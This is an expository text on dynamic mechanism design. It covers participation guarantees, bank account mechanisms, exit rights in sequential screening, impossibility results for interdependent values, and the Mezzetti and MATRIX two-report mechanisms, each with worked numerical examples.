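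The designer can be the one who is wrong. Suppose Ada's test result is "promising", which he takes to mean a 50% chance when she knows it means 90%. If she reports it honestly, she expects to gain 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.04, or about 0.45. If she claims a result that he takes to mean 80% or more, she gets the object at once for 0.4 and expects to gain 0.5. Her lie corrects his mistake, because a bidder with a 90% chance should get the object immediately, whereas Ben's departure made the decision worse.

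Bergemann and Välimäki note that efficient mechanisms over many periods are not "detail free", since the designer needs the probabilities even to choose the outcome. They also suggest that buyers and sellers often disagree about the future, and that this may help explain why search engines sell most advertising in separate auctions even though long-term contracts could be more efficient.

### A guarantee for every sequence of types

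A stronger participation condition does without forecasts. It requires that an honest agent's total payoff be non-negative for every sequence of types that can occur:

Σ_t δ^t [v_i(a_t, θ_i,t) − p_i,t] ≥ 0

The pivot mechanism fails this test in the waiting example. A stricter version requires v_i(a_t, θ_i,t) − p_i,t ≥ 0 in every period, so that an agent never pays more than the current outcome is worth to her. Balseiro, Mirrokni and colleagues (2018) call this "periodic individual rationality" in *Dynamic Double Auctions*. This condition differs from Bergemann and Välimäki's periodic condition, which lets expected future gains make up for a loss today.

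If no period brings a loss, the total cannot be negative. The total can also be nonnegative when some periods bring losses, because gains in other periods can cover them. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts*, show that changing the dates of the payments is enough to turn a guarantee of no total loss into a guarantee of no loss in any period.

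*Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) gives the example of an executive who may fly to a meeting every week and learns only in that week what the flight is worth to him. Suppose there are two weeks, each flight is worth $100 or $200 with equal chances, and there is no discounting. Selling each flight separately earns the airline $100 a flight on average, whether the price is $100 or $200. Selling the second flight in advance for its average value of $150 raises the airline's expected total from $200 to $250, but the executive may then pay $150 for a flight worth $100 to him.

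The airline can earn more than it would from separate sales without exposing the buyer to an overall loss. It sells him the first flight for $100 and asks what it was worth to him. If he answers $200, he owes $50 next week and can then buy the second flight for $100. If he answers $100, he owes nothing, but the second flight costs $200. The lower price is worth $50 to him on average, the same amount he owes for it, so he has no reason to lie. The airline earns $250 if he answers $200 and an average of $200 if he answers $100. Its overall average is $225, the most it can earn in this case under the guarantee.

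When the first flight is worth $200, the airline can collect the same $250 on different dates.

| Payment in week 1 | Payment in week 2 | Payoff in week 1 | Payoff in week 2 if the flight is worth $100 | Payoff in week 2 if it is worth $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $150 | $100 | −$50 | $50 |
| $150 | $100 | $50 | $0 | $100 |
| $200 | $50 | $0 | $50 | $150 |

As in the machine lease, the payment dates affect participation but not truthfulness. With the first schedule, the executive can lose $50 in the second week and would leave if he could. The last row is the extreme version that Mirrokni and colleagues describe, in which the buyer pays his full value in every period until the last, when the seller settles the difference. With discounting, the seller also has to adjust for interest.

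No change of dates would help Ada in the waiting example, because her total is negative when her value turns out to be 0.

A guarantee for "every sequence" of types covers only the sequences that someone has thought of. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) considers agents who may become aware of new possibilities while the mechanism runs. It distinguishes a participation guarantee that holds throughout from one that covers only what the agents could foresee at the start, and gives an assumption under which a dynamic version of VCG provides the second.

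### Bidders who know their values from the start

Agents are easier to protect when their own types never change. Suppose a city has one permit for a street market that can be used this week or next. Ben wants it this week and values it at 6. Ada wants it next week and values it at 10. There is a 20% chance that Cleo will arrive next week and value it at 20. Without discounting, keeping the permit for next week has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. If Ada were not there, the city would give the permit to Ben, because waiting for Cleo has an expected value of only 4. Ada's marginal contribution is therefore 12 − 6 = 6.

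The pivot mechanism charges her 6 − 4 = 2 this week for keeping the permit from Ben, and she loses this money if Cleo comes. Two other mechanisms make the same decisions without exposing her to a loss.

The economist Konrad Mierendorff introduced the *dynamic Vickrey auction*, which Bergemann and Välimäki single out for its strong participation guarantee. Ada pays only if she gets the permit. Her price is then her threshold payment of 2.5, the value v that solves 0.8v + 4 = 6.

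*Online VCG*, which goes back to work by David Parkes and Satinder Singh, records each agent's marginal contribution as calculated when she arrives. When she leaves, she pays the value she has received minus that contribution. Ada pays 10 − 6 = 4 if she gets the permit and receives 6 if she does not.

| Mechanism | Ada's total if Cleo stays away | Ada's total if Cleo comes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
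| Dynamic pivot | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Dynamic Vickrey | 7.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Online VCG | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ada reports once, and reporting honestly is best for her on average over who may arrive later. The city collects an average of 2 from her under all three rules, so protecting her costs it nothing on average. Under online VCG, the city must pay her 6 when Cleo comes, but it can take this from the 10 Cleo pays for displacing her.

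Neither rule works for Ada in the waiting example, who has yet to learn her value. If she paid only on winning, a price of about 0.49 would give her the same expected payoff of 0.23. But if her chance of a high value were only 2%, she would claim 50%, because Ben would have to wait and she would pay nothing unless her value turned out to be 1. Only a price of 1 would stop her from exaggerating, unless the designer paid unpromising bidders to be honest. Fixing her final payoff at 0.23, as online VCG would, also fails. Her payment would rise with the value she reported next week, so she would report just over 0.4.

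### Bank accounts

Mirrokni and colleagues study one buyer, who sees a new set of items in each period. His values are independent from one period to the next, and both sides know the probabilities. Their *bank account mechanism* sums up the whole history in one number, the buyer's balance. In each period:

1. The seller takes an amount from the account, which depends only on the balance.
2. The buyer reports his value in a sale that would be truthful if it stood alone.
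3. The mechanism credits the account with an amount that depends on his report.

Under the first schedule for the two flights, an executive who values the first flight at $200 gains $100 on it, and $50 of this gain goes into the account. The following week, the airline takes the $50 and offers the second flight for $100 instead of $200.

In such a mechanism, the buyer's expected gain from each period's sale, minus the amount the seller takes from the balance, must not depend on the balance. The buyer then has no reason to distort today's report in order to change the balance. A deposit must also not exceed the buyer's gain in that period, and the seller must not take more than the balance. The buyer's total gain so far is then always at least his balance, so it never becomes negative. Truthful reporting is optimal after every history, but only on average over future values.

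Mirrokni and colleagues prove that for any truthful mechanism with the guarantee, some bank account mechanism gives the buyer the same expected payoff and the seller at least as much revenue. Finding the best one can be laborious, so they also construct simple versions. When the seller offers one item per period, these earn at least a third of the highest possible revenue if the seller may use lotteries, and at least a fifth if not.

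Ashlagi and colleagues independently reached similar results. Their optimal mechanism also keeps a single number, and the buyer pays the full value of what he gets in every period except perhaps the last, as in the bottom row of the flight table. A simpler mechanism, which chooses at random between two methods, earns at least half of the maximum. One method charges the best separate price in each period, and the other sells with a probability that depends on past reports but not on the current one. When there is no last period, a mechanism that looks back only one period earns no more than separate prices do.

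The gain over separate sales has no upper limit. Ashlagi and colleagues retell an example in which the buyer's value for the first item lies between 1 and n, and exceeds any x in that range with probability 1/x. Every posted price in that range earns 1 on average. The second item follows the same pattern with values up to e^n, so its average value is n + 1. Separate sales earn 2 in total. The seller can instead let the buyer name a price b for the first item and give him the second free with probability b/(n + 1). Each dollar he bids returns, on average, a dollar's worth of the second item, so he loses nothing by bidding his true value, and the seller earns 1 + ln n. For n = 1,000 this is about 7.9.

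This proves that the gap can be large, but a seller could hardly use the mechanism in practice. The buyer is indifferent between all bids. If he thinks the second item is worth even 1% less on average than the seller does, he expects only 99 cents back for each dollar he bids, so he bids the minimum of 1. With n = 1,000, the average value of 1,001 also depends on possible values of up to about 10^434.

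### Several traders, and buyers who learn late

Balseiro and colleagues consider a platform, such as a ride-hailing service, where one seller and several buyers meet repeatedly, with new values each time. The platform must give both sides an incentive to report their values truthfully. It may never pay a buyer or charge the seller, and no trade may leave anyone worse off. The state consists of each agent's *promised utility*, the expected future gain that the platform still owes her.

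At first, the buyer with the highest value pays that value and the seller receives only his cost. Agents are willing to report honestly because a buyer who reports a higher value, or a seller who reports a lower cost, is promised more. Once the buyers' payments pass a threshold, the platform starts to keep its promises. The winning buyer then pays the second-highest value, and the seller receives the highest value. The mechanism is within-period EPIC.

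In this second phase the platform subsidises trade, as VCG does for a single sale. But the first phase can take up nearly all of a long relationship, so the platform's average profit approaches the entire gain from trade, and the platform very probably covers its subsidies overall. Its participation guarantee costs almost nothing in the long run, provided values are independent over time and everyone knows their distribution.

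In all these mechanisms, a buyer knows her value before she pays. But an advertiser often learns what a slot was worth only after using it. A guarantee against losses then requires a refund when the slot turns out to be worthless, and an advertiser who did well can falsely claim that the slot was worthless to get the refund. Weiran Shen, Zihe Wang and Song Zuo prove that no non-trivial auction can be both exactly truthful and free of losses in this setting. They use *credit accounts* to turn any auction that is truthful and acceptable in advance into one that rules out losses but is only approximately truthful. The conversion does not require common knowledge between the seller and the buyers.

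### Sales with a right to withdraw

A seller with only one item has no later sale in which to repay the buyer. In a standard model, the buyer first learns something about his value for the item and later learns the value itself. The seller can ask about the early information, a practice economists call *sequential screening*.

Suppose 80% of travellers are regulars, who have a 75% chance of valuing next week's flight at $200. The others have a 25% chance. Anyone who does not value it at $200 values it at $100. If travellers must keep to their contracts, the airline can offer a choice between paying $175 now and waiting to buy at $200 next week. The regulars pay now, since $175 is their average value, and the others wait. The airline earns 0.8 × 175 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 200 = $150 per traveller.

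If the law lets travellers return a ticket for a full refund, a regular whose flight turns out to be worth $100 will return the $175 ticket. The airline can then do no better than to ignore the early information and charge everyone $200 next week, which earns 0.65 × 200 = $130. The buyer then makes one choice, at a fixed price, and needs no forecast.

Krähmer and Strausz, in *The Benefits of Sequential Screening*, also find that in the standard model, once the buyer can withdraw at the end, the best contract depends only on his final information. They conclude that asking the buyer early helps a seller because it relaxes the participation constraints, not because it makes honesty easier to secure. In the example, the airline earned its extra $20 by holding regulars to tickets they no longer wanted at that price.

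A single contract is not always best for the seller. Dirk Bergemann, Francisco Castro and Gabriel Weintraub worked out exactly when it is best if the early information takes one of two forms. In the remaining cases, the seller gains by asking the buyer for that information. Krähmer and Strausz later found that a seller who can vary the quantity can also gain by asking.

*The Effect of Exit Rights on Cost-based Procurement Contracts* (Andrade, Castro-Pires and Moreira, 2023) finds that the simple contract is again optimal in public procurement, under different assumptions. A firm has a rough estimate of a project's cost when it signs, later learns whether the cost is high or low, and can then quit. If quitting later is nearly as good for the firm as never signing, the agency should ignore the estimate and pay according to the final cost alone. If the agency knew the estimate, it would want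 to give a high-cost firm weaker incentives to cut costs when the estimate had been optimistic. But when firms can quit, getting them to report their estimates honestly requires the opposite pattern, so the agency does better by offering every firm the same contract.

An agency that underrates the firm's option to quit may still try to use the estimates. Every firm then reports the lowest cost and quits if the cost turns out to be high. Andrade and colleagues connect this to large transport projects, citing a sample of 258 projects in 20 countries, 86% of which cost more than first estimated. Competition solves the problem only if quitting is unattractive, in which case an agency with many bidders can get honest estimates at almost no cost. If quitting is attractive, any firm can claim the best estimate, win, and quit when costs are high. The agency therefore has to leave some profit to every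 bidder, and the total profit it leaves grows without limit as more bidders join.

### Why designers accept the cost

The law sometimes limits the losses that a designer can impose on participants. Ashlagi and colleagues point to the European Union's 2011 rules, under which online shoppers can return goods. Limited liability has a similar effect, because the owners of a bankrupt company lose at most what they have put into it. A deposit paid in advance could solve this problem, but Andrade and colleagues note that many firms lack the cash. They also mention a 2017 Brazilian law that lets holders of infrastructure concessions give them up and recover their investment if they can show that the concession is not viable.

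On advertising exchanges, the guarantee matters for practical reasons. Without it, the mechanism with the highest revenue can require a large payment before the first auction in return for good terms later. Mirrokni and colleagues argue that such commitments make dynamic mechanisms hard to adopt, and that traditional long-term contracts already keep smaller advertisers out.

The guarantee also protects an honest buyer whose forecast differs from the seller's, but such a buyer may still prefer to lie. In the two-flight example, suppose the executive thinks that the second flight has only a 20% chance of being worth $200. The lower price is worth $20 to him, so he will not pay $50 for it. He therefore says that the first flight was worth $100 even if it was worth $200, and the airline expects to earn $200 from him under its own forecast instead of $250.

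The amount of efficiency lost to the guarantee depends on whether the parties can pay each other. With payments, Balseiro and colleagues come close to full efficiency. Caro Burnett and Carrasco, in *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, consider two partners who repeatedly make a joint decision and cannot pay each other. A partner who gets his way today can compensate the other only by giving up influence later, and a partner with too little influence left will leave. The result stays a fixed distance from efficiency, however patient the partners are.

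### Recent work on exit in long relationships

A worker's right to quit limits what an employer can charge, but the employer can still decide when to pay. *Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu, 2026) studies a worker whose daily cost of working is private and who can never owe the employer money. Suppose the cost is uniform between 0 and 1 and a day's work is worth 1.2 to the employer. With one day, the best wage is 0.6, and the worker turns up 60% of the time. With two days, the employer can hold back the 0.6 and pay the worker 1.1 at the end, only if he turns up on both days. A worker who came on the first day then comes on the second whatever his cost, and the second day adds only 0.5 to the wage bill.

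Over several days, the best scheme often lets the worker choose when to start and pays him only if he then works every day until the end. If there are three days, the worker's costs are between 1 and 2, and his work is worth 2 a day, this scheme raises the employer's expected profit from 0.75 to 1.01. Liu compares it to the bonuses Uber pays drivers for consecutive trips.

Limited liability in this sense is weaker than a guarantee against losses. A worker whose costs are 0.4 on the first day and 0.9 on the second receives 1.1 and loses 0.2 overall. He still works on the second day because he would forfeit the whole 1.1 if he quit.

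Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Dynamic Screening with Liquidity Constraints*, study agents who cannot bear a loss in any period, even if they want to. An agent must default publicly if the contract demands more than he has. Because a lie that leads to default exposes him, honesty should be easier to secure than when he can leave freely. Krähmer and Strausz find that the best contract is nevertheless the same as under the stricter truthfulness constraints of earlier work.

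The opposite problem arises when the buyer pays first and the seller can run off with the money. In Martimort and Simons (2026), in *Optimal Stationary Contracts under One-Sided Enforcement and Persistent Adverse Selection*, the seller knows his unit cost, which never changes, and a court can make him pay a penalty Π if he fails to deliver. His most tempting plan is to claim the lowest cost, collect the largest payment t_max and leave. To prevent this, a per-period profit of U must satisfy

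U/(1 − δ) ≥ t_max − Π

In their example, costs lie between 1 and 2, δ is 0.8 and the usual contract pays the lowest-cost seller 7 per period. If the penalty is 7 or more, no seller can gain under that contract by collecting a payment and then paying the penalty. If it is between 5.25 and 7, the buyer caps the largest payment at the penalty and orders the same quantity from all sellers with low enough costs. If it is below 5.25, even the seller with the highest cost must earn a profit. With a penalty of 5, he earns 0.0625 per period, worth 0.3125 in total, which is exactly what he would gain by claiming the lowest cost, collecting 5.3125 and paying the penalty. Martimort and Simons consider only contracts with the same terms in every period, so a contract whose terms change over time might do better.

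Agents may also leave because they have learned how a mechanism works. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2026) give the example of a seller who knows whether demand is high or low. He offers a good for free when demand is low and for 1.5 when it is high. Buyers value the good at 0.5 or 1, and high values are more common when demand is high. Before the first sale, both types of buyer expect to break even. After the first sale, the price reveals the state of demand, and a buyer who has just paid 1.5 never comes back. Doval and Smolin find that when values are private and the seller uses the same mechanism repeatedly, he can do no better than to reveal what he knows at the start.

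The party that designed the contract can also have the right to leave. Bozzoli and Pommey, in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, study a project owner who learns what continuing would cost her only after the worker has put in his effort. She may prefer a contract she can end at will, one that binds her completely, or something in between that compensates the worker. Her choice is always socially inefficient, and a small compulsory termination fee, as in some employment laws, recovers part of the loss.

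## When one agent's type affects another's value

The dynamic pivot mechanism charges each agent for her effect on the others, which the designer calculates from the others' reports. With interdependent values, he also needs the agent's report to calculate what an outcome is worth to the others, so she can lower her payment by misreporting her type. In the earlier auction, where each bidder's type was a single number, a price based on the rival's report solved this problem. Such a price often cannot solve it when types have several parts.

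Suppose a painting is worth x + c to Ada and y + c to Ben, where c is its resale price. Ada knows x and c, while Ben knows only y, and all three numbers lie between 0 and 10. Since either owner could resell the painting, it should go to Ada exactly when x is greater than y.

Let y be 4. If x is 6 and c is 2, the painting is worth 8 to Ada and 6 to Ben, so she should get it. If x is 2 and c is 6, it is still worth 8 to her but 10 to Ben, so he should get it. Ada's payoff depends only on the sum of x and c, so these two types of Ada have the same preferences over winning, losing and paying. Both types will report truthfully only if they are indifferent between winning and losing, which requires a price of 8. But if x were half a unit higher in each case, the price would have to be 8.5 for the same reason, and EPIC allows Ada only one price for each report by Ben.

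Requiring honesty to be optimal only on average does not help. Let U(v) be the most that Ada can expect when the painting is worth v to her, and suppose that some type with this value wins with probability q. Types with slightly different values, v + ε and v − ε, could copy that type's report and expect at least U(v) + qε and U(v) − qε, respectively. So q must equal the slope of U at v wherever U has a single slope, which is at almost every value. At those values, all types with the same v must have the same chance of winning. But if y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, efficiency requires a 60% chance when x is 6 and a 20% chance when x is 2.

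### Two impossibility theorems

Eric Maskin noticed this problem in 1992 for the sale of one object. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that it is much more general. The result is easiest to state for linear values, which Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) use in an earlier version of the paper. Agents have quasi-linear utility and statistically independent types. Agent i's type has one part, s_k, for each alternative k. Raising s_k by one unit raises her own value of k by α_k and the total value of k to everyone, including her, by β_k. If a mechanism is efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible, then

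α_k/α_l = β_k/β_l

for any two alternatives k and l that both have a positive chance of being chosen for all her types near some type. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this the *congruence condition*. It holds when values are private, because α and β are then equal, and when her information affects everyone's values equally. Apart from such special cases, it holds only by coincidence.

For example, suppose each unit of s_A adds 1 to agent i's value of A and affects nobody else, while each unit of s_B adds 1 to her value of B and 1 to another agent's. Her own preference depends on s_A − s_B, but efficiency depends on s_A − 2s_B. Suppose that, apart from the effect of s_B, the other agents' values total 2 for A and 0 for B. If her type (s_A, s_B) is (5, 3), A is efficient, with a total value of 7 against 6 for B. If it is (7, 5), B is efficient, with 10 against 9 for A. Both types prefer A by 2, so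 payments cannot reliably separate them.

The general proof also uses slopes. Let q_k be the probability of alternative k, averaged over the others' types. Under any truthful mechanism, α_k q_k is the slope of agent i's expected payoff with respect to s_k. The order in which one differentiates a smooth function does not matter, so

α_k ∂q_k/∂s_l = α_l ∂q_l/∂s_k

Efficiency requires the same equation with β in place of α. Both can hold only if the ratios agree.

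The theorem holds even with unlimited subsidies and compulsory participation. Jehiel and Moldovanu conclude that, under the theorem's conditions, no bidding format can make an auction of several different objects fully efficient. But the loss can be small. If the painting were worth y + 0.01c to Ben, the efficient decision would differ between Ada's two types with a value of 8 only if y lay between 7.94 and 7.98, and a wrong decision would reduce total value by at most 0.04.

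The second theorem covers inefficient decision rules as well as efficient ones. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved that when types have several dimensions and values are interdependent, payments can make a deterministic rule EPIC only if the rule is constant, meaning that it picks the same alternative whatever the agents report. This holds for all but exceptional valuation functions.

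Suppose a rule picks A for some types and B for others. Given the others' types, an agent can face only one difference in payment between A and B. If a tiny change in her type switches the decision, she must be indifferent between the two at that difference. When her type is a single number, there is typically one switching point for each combination of the others' types, so the designer can choose the difference to fit it. When her type has two parts, the switching points form a curve, and her gain from A over B must be the same all along it. Every other agent who cares about the choice must also be indifferent at these switching points. Jehiel and colleagues show that certain rates at which one piece of information can replace another must therefore be equal for all agents. Most valuation functions do not have this property.

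Liu (2018), in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations*, notes that Crémer and McLean's side payments make efficiency compatible with Bayesian truthfulness when types are correlated. Correlation does not make efficiency compatible with EPIC, because an efficient EPIC mechanism would stay truthful for every distribution of types, including the independent ones that the 2001 theorem covers.

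Later papers sometimes conflate the two theorems. Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, credit Jehiel and Moldovanu with the claim that, under interdependent values, every efficient and EPIC mechanism must be constant. This is false without a condition on the dimension of types. For example, the earlier auction in which each bidder's value was her own signal plus half her rival's is efficient and EPIC but not constant.

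### Single-number types and private goods

When each type is a single number, congruence only requires two rankings of the alternatives to agree for every agent. One ranks them by how much a rise in the agent's signal adds to her own value, and the other by how much it adds to the agents' total value. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that an efficient, truthful mechanism exists if this condition holds. The mechanism charges each agent for the cumulative effect of her report on the others, and the payments do not depend on the distribution of types.

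The earlier auction meets this condition because a bidder's signal affects her own value more than it affects her rival's value, a property called *single crossing*. If the rival's signal had a weight of 2 instead of 0.5, the bidder with the lower signal would value the object more. A bidder who raised her report above her rival's would then lose the object under an efficient rule, and no price could make that rule truthful.

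The 2006 theorem does not apply to the sale of private goods, even when types have several parts. As Bikhchandani points out, the theorem assumes that at least two agents care about the choice between any two outcomes. If Ben cares only about what he gets himself, then only Ada cares whether a seller keeps an object or gives it to her. Bikhchandani constructs an EPIC mechanism for such sales, assuming that better news for one bidder raises that bidder's value by at least as much as anyone else's.

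When y = 4, the mechanism sells the painting to Ada only if her value exceeds the highest value Ben could have, given hers. Since c can be as high as 10, her value must exceed 14, and she pays 14 if she wins. Ben gets the painting if y is greater than x, and he pays Ada's value, x + c. If x and c are both 9, Ada wins. But if x is 6 and c is 2, the seller keeps the painting, although Ada values it at 8.

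This mechanism sells the object only to the bidder who values it most, and no other EPIC mechanism with that property is more efficient. An EPIC mechanism that occasionally sold to a different bidder might be more efficient, because it could sell more often.

### Reporting values after the decision

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, observed that the earlier impossibility results had implicitly assumed that agents cannot observe what an outcome is worth to them before they pay. If they can, the designer can ask for two reports. The agents first report their types, r, and the designer picks the efficient outcome for those types. Each agent then learns her own value and reports it as z_i. Finally, agent i pays

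p_i = h_i(r_-i) − Σ_{j≠i} z_j

where h_i can be any function of the others' type reports. If the others are truthful in both reports, her payoff is the total of everyone's actual values minus a term that she cannot affect. She therefore wants the efficient outcome, which she gets by reporting her type honestly.

This separates Ada's two types. If Ben gets the painting, he reports its value to him, y + c, and Ada receives that amount. Apart from the fixed term, her payoff is x + c if she wins and y + c if she loses, so she wants to win exactly when x is greater than y. Ben's second report contains the information about c that Ada could have hidden.

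Advertisers who can get a refund by calling a slot worthless have a reason to lie about its value. Mezzetti's payments avoid this because an agent's report of her own value does not affect what she pays. But this also means she gains nothing by reporting it accurately. Nath and Zoeter note that truthfulness in this second report is therefore an assumption, although honesty in the first report depends on it. Liu adds that if reporting took any effort, agents would rather leave at that stage.

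The extra report also helps a designer pursue goals other than efficiency, such as revenue. In a companion paper, Mezzetti (2007) gives conditions under which a seller who knows nothing about the bidders' types can collect all, or nearly all, of the gains from a sale.

### The MATRIX mechanism

In *Dynamic Mechanism Design for Markets with Strategic Resources*, Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2012) combined Mezzetti's two reports with the dynamic pivot mechanism. Like Mezzetti, they assumed that agents report their values truthfully when they gain nothing by lying. Nath and Zoeter removed this assumption for a single decision by fining agents whose two reports disagree. The MATRIX mechanism of Nath and colleagues uses the same fine over many periods.

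Their motivating example is hospitals that send scans to outside experts. A hospital knows how hard its cases are, and each expert knows his own skill, which may change over time. Both affect the value of the work to the hospital and its cost to the expert. Types follow a Markov process, and each agent's next type depends only on her own current type and the outcome. There are two further restrictions:

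- The designer can choose any group of agents to take part.
- An agent who is not chosen has a value of zero, and the value of one who is chosen depends only on the types of the chosen agents.

In each period, the agents report their types, r, and the designer chooses the group a* that maximises expected total value over time. Each agent then observes her own value and reports it as z_i. As before, W is the largest expected total value with everyone present, and W_-i is the same figure for the others alone. Agent i pays

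p_i = W_-i(r_-i) − Σ_{j≠i} z_j − δE[W_-i(θ′_-i) | a*, r_-i] + (z_i − v_i(a*, r))²

Apart from the last term, this is the pivot payment with the others' observed values in place of values computed from the first reports. The last term is a penalty, which is zero if the value she reports matches the value implied by the first reports.

To define truthfulness, let U_i(r_i, z_i; θ) be agent i's expected payoff from today on if she reports r_i and then z_i, the others are truthful in both reports, and everyone is truthful from tomorrow on. The mechanism is within-period EPIC if

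U_i(θ_i, v_i(a*(θ), θ); θ) ≥ U_i(r_i, z_i; θ)

for every agent, period and profile of current types θ, and for every pair of reports r_i and z_i. It is within-period EPIR if the left side is never negative.

### A task owner who understates the difficulty

In a single-period example, a task owner knows that her task has difficulty d = 2, and an expert has skill 1. If both are chosen, the owner's value is 6/d and the expert's is −2d, because the work takes effort. Otherwise both values are zero. With d = 2, the values are 3 and −4, so the task should not go ahead. If the owner claims that d = 1, the designer calculates values of 6 and −2 and chooses both agents.

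With only one report, the pivot mechanism charges the owner 2, the cost it calculates for the expert. The owner gets a value of 3, so she gains 1 by lying.

Under MATRIX, the expert observes a cost of 4 and reports a value of −4, so the owner pays 4 plus any penalty. Her payoff is

3 − 4 − (z − 6)²

where z is the value that she reports. If she repeats the lie by reporting 6, she loses 1. If she reports her actual value of 3, the penalty is 9 and she loses 10. The truth about d would have given her zero.

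When d really is 1, the owner pays 2 and the expert receives 6. Each ends up with 4, the full value of the project, and the designer has to supply the difference of 4. In simulations with one task owner and two production teams, Nath and colleagues found that their mechanism without the penalty also ran deficits for some types and sometimes paid the buyer or charged a seller.

This example does not need a second report. The owner's type is a single number, and a lower difficulty raises both her own value and the total. The task should go ahead if d is at most √3 (about 1.73), so the designer can charge her the task's value to her at that threshold, 6/√3 (about 3.46). With d = 2 she would lose money by claiming a difficulty below the threshold, and with d = 1 she gains about 2.54. If the expert has no private information, the designer can pay him his calculated cost and never runs a deficit.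 MATRIX is more useful when types have several parts, or when ranking types by the owner's value gives a different order from ranking them by the total, because its proof doesn't assume that types can be ordered this way.

### Why truthful reporting is best under MATRIX

We need only consider an agent who lies today and is truthful from tomorrow on, by the one-period deviation principle. We write a for the outcome after her false report.

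1. From tomorrow on, she can expect her marginal contribution, M_i(θ′) = W(θ′) − W_-i(θ′_-i). Her payoff is therefore

   v_i(a, θ) − p_i + δE[M_i(θ′) | a, θ]

2. The others truthfully report the values that they observe, so z_j = v_j(a, θ). Inserting the payment gives

   Σ_j v_j(a, θ) + δE[W_-i(θ′_-i) | a, θ_-i] − W_-i(θ_-i) − penalty + δE[M_i(θ′) | a, θ]

   where the sum now includes agent i. The pivot proof needed private values at this point.

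3. Since M_i contains −W_-i, the two forecasts of W_-i cancel. This requires *independent type transitions*, so that agent i's report does not affect the forecast of the others' types. It also requires the restriction on values, so that her type does not affect what the others could achieve without her.

4. What remains is the total value of choosing a today and the efficient policy afterwards, minus W_-i(θ_-i) and the penalty. This is at most W(θ) − W_-i(θ_-i), or M_i(θ). Truthful reports lead to the efficient outcome and no penalty, so they give her exactly M_i(θ).

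If all the first reports were truthful, an agent who misreports her value in the second report incurs a penalty and gains nothing, so the truth is her unique best report.

Participation requires M_i(θ) to be non-negative. Any group that the others could form without agent i is also available when she is present. If she is left out, her value is zero and the others' values are the same as they would be without her. W is therefore at least as large as W_-i, and the mechanism is within-period EPIR.

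In the painting example, Ada's information matters even if she is not chosen, and she can gain by lying about it. Without her, Ben would have a painting worth y + c, and the designer knows c only from her. If x is 6, c is 2 and y is 4, she wins and should pay 6. If she claims that c is 0, and later that the painting is worth 6 to her, she still wins but pays only 4 and avoids the penalty. The restriction also fails in an example from Jehiel and Moldovanu, where competing firms buy licences for an invention. A firm without a licence can lose profit to the firms that have one, and its loss depends on their costs.

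Nath and colleagues show that the designer need not be able to choose every possible group. Truthfulness holds if each agent has a set of outcomes in which she gets no value and her type does not affect the others. For participation, these outcomes must also be available when she is present. Suppose a project is worth 4 in total with an expert, but would be worth 5 to the others with a stand-in who is available only when the expert is absent. The expert's marginal contribution is then −1, so he would rather leave, although he would report truthfully if he had to take part.

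### What "ex post" covers

The reason Nath and colleagues give for the word "ex-post" describes an interim condition. Their inequality is stronger than that, because it covers every profile of types and every value report. Even an agent who knew all the others' types would not gain by lying, as long as the others reported truthfully.

Keeping the first reports secret still matters, because the inequality assumes that the expert reports −4 even after the owner has lied. If the first reports are public, he can see that the owner claimed d = 1 and that the designer expects him to report −2. Reporting −4 would cost him a penalty of 4, so he reports −2. The owner then pays only 2, reports a value of 6 to avoid her own penalty, and again gains 1 from her lie. When everyone matches the first reports in this way, the second reports add no information, and MATRIX works like the pivot mechanism with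 a single report.

Nath and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say that when the first reports are public, truthful reporting under MATRIX is an ex-post equilibrium but not a *subgame perfect* one. Subgame perfection requires each agent's plan to remain best after anything everyone can observe, including someone else's lie. They therefore keep the first reports secret.

Keeping reports secret may not be enough, because an agent who is chosen can sometimes infer what another agent reported. Suppose the difficulty can only be 1 or 2. The designer chooses the expert only if the owner reports 1, so an expert who is chosen and then finds that the work costs him 4 knows that she lied. He reports −2, as he would if he had seen her report.

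If the difficulty can be anything from 1 to 2, he can still tell that the owner reported at most 1.73. If he thinks every report between 1 and 1.73 is equally likely, he can minimise his expected penalty by reporting about −2.73, and the owner gains 0.27. She gains from lying whenever he expects her report to have been below 1.5 on average.

The expert would have no such evidence if honest reports could also have led to the choice. Suppose that a third participant gains either 2 or nothing from the project and reports this privately. If the difficulty is 2 and the third participant gains 2, the project is worth 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 in total. An expert who trusts the others will assume that he was chosen for this reason and report −4. If the third participant actually gains nothing, the owner loses 1 by lying. So secrecy protects the mechanism only if the agents cannot rule out that everyone was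 honest.

Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, study a condition that accounts for such inferences by requiring each agent's strategy to be best given exactly what the mechanism reveals. An expert who learns from being chosen that the owner lied, and still reports −4, would violate this condition. They show by example that posterior implementation can be possible where ex-post implementation is not.

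### Strict honesty or robustness to lies

Mezzetti's mechanism does not have this problem. The expert's value report does not affect his own payment, so he has no reason to change it after learning of a lie. Truthful reporting is therefore subgame perfect even if the first reports are public. However, the expert also has no positive reason to report accurately.

| Payment rule | Expert's value report after the owner's lie | Owner's payoff from lying | Does honesty about values ever pay strictly more? |
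|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot, one report | None | 1 | Not applicable |
| Two reports, no penalty | −4 | −1 | No |
| MATRIX, expert cannot detect the lie | −4 | −1 | Yes, if the first reports were true |
| MATRIX, first reports public | −2 | 1 | Yes, if the first reports were true |

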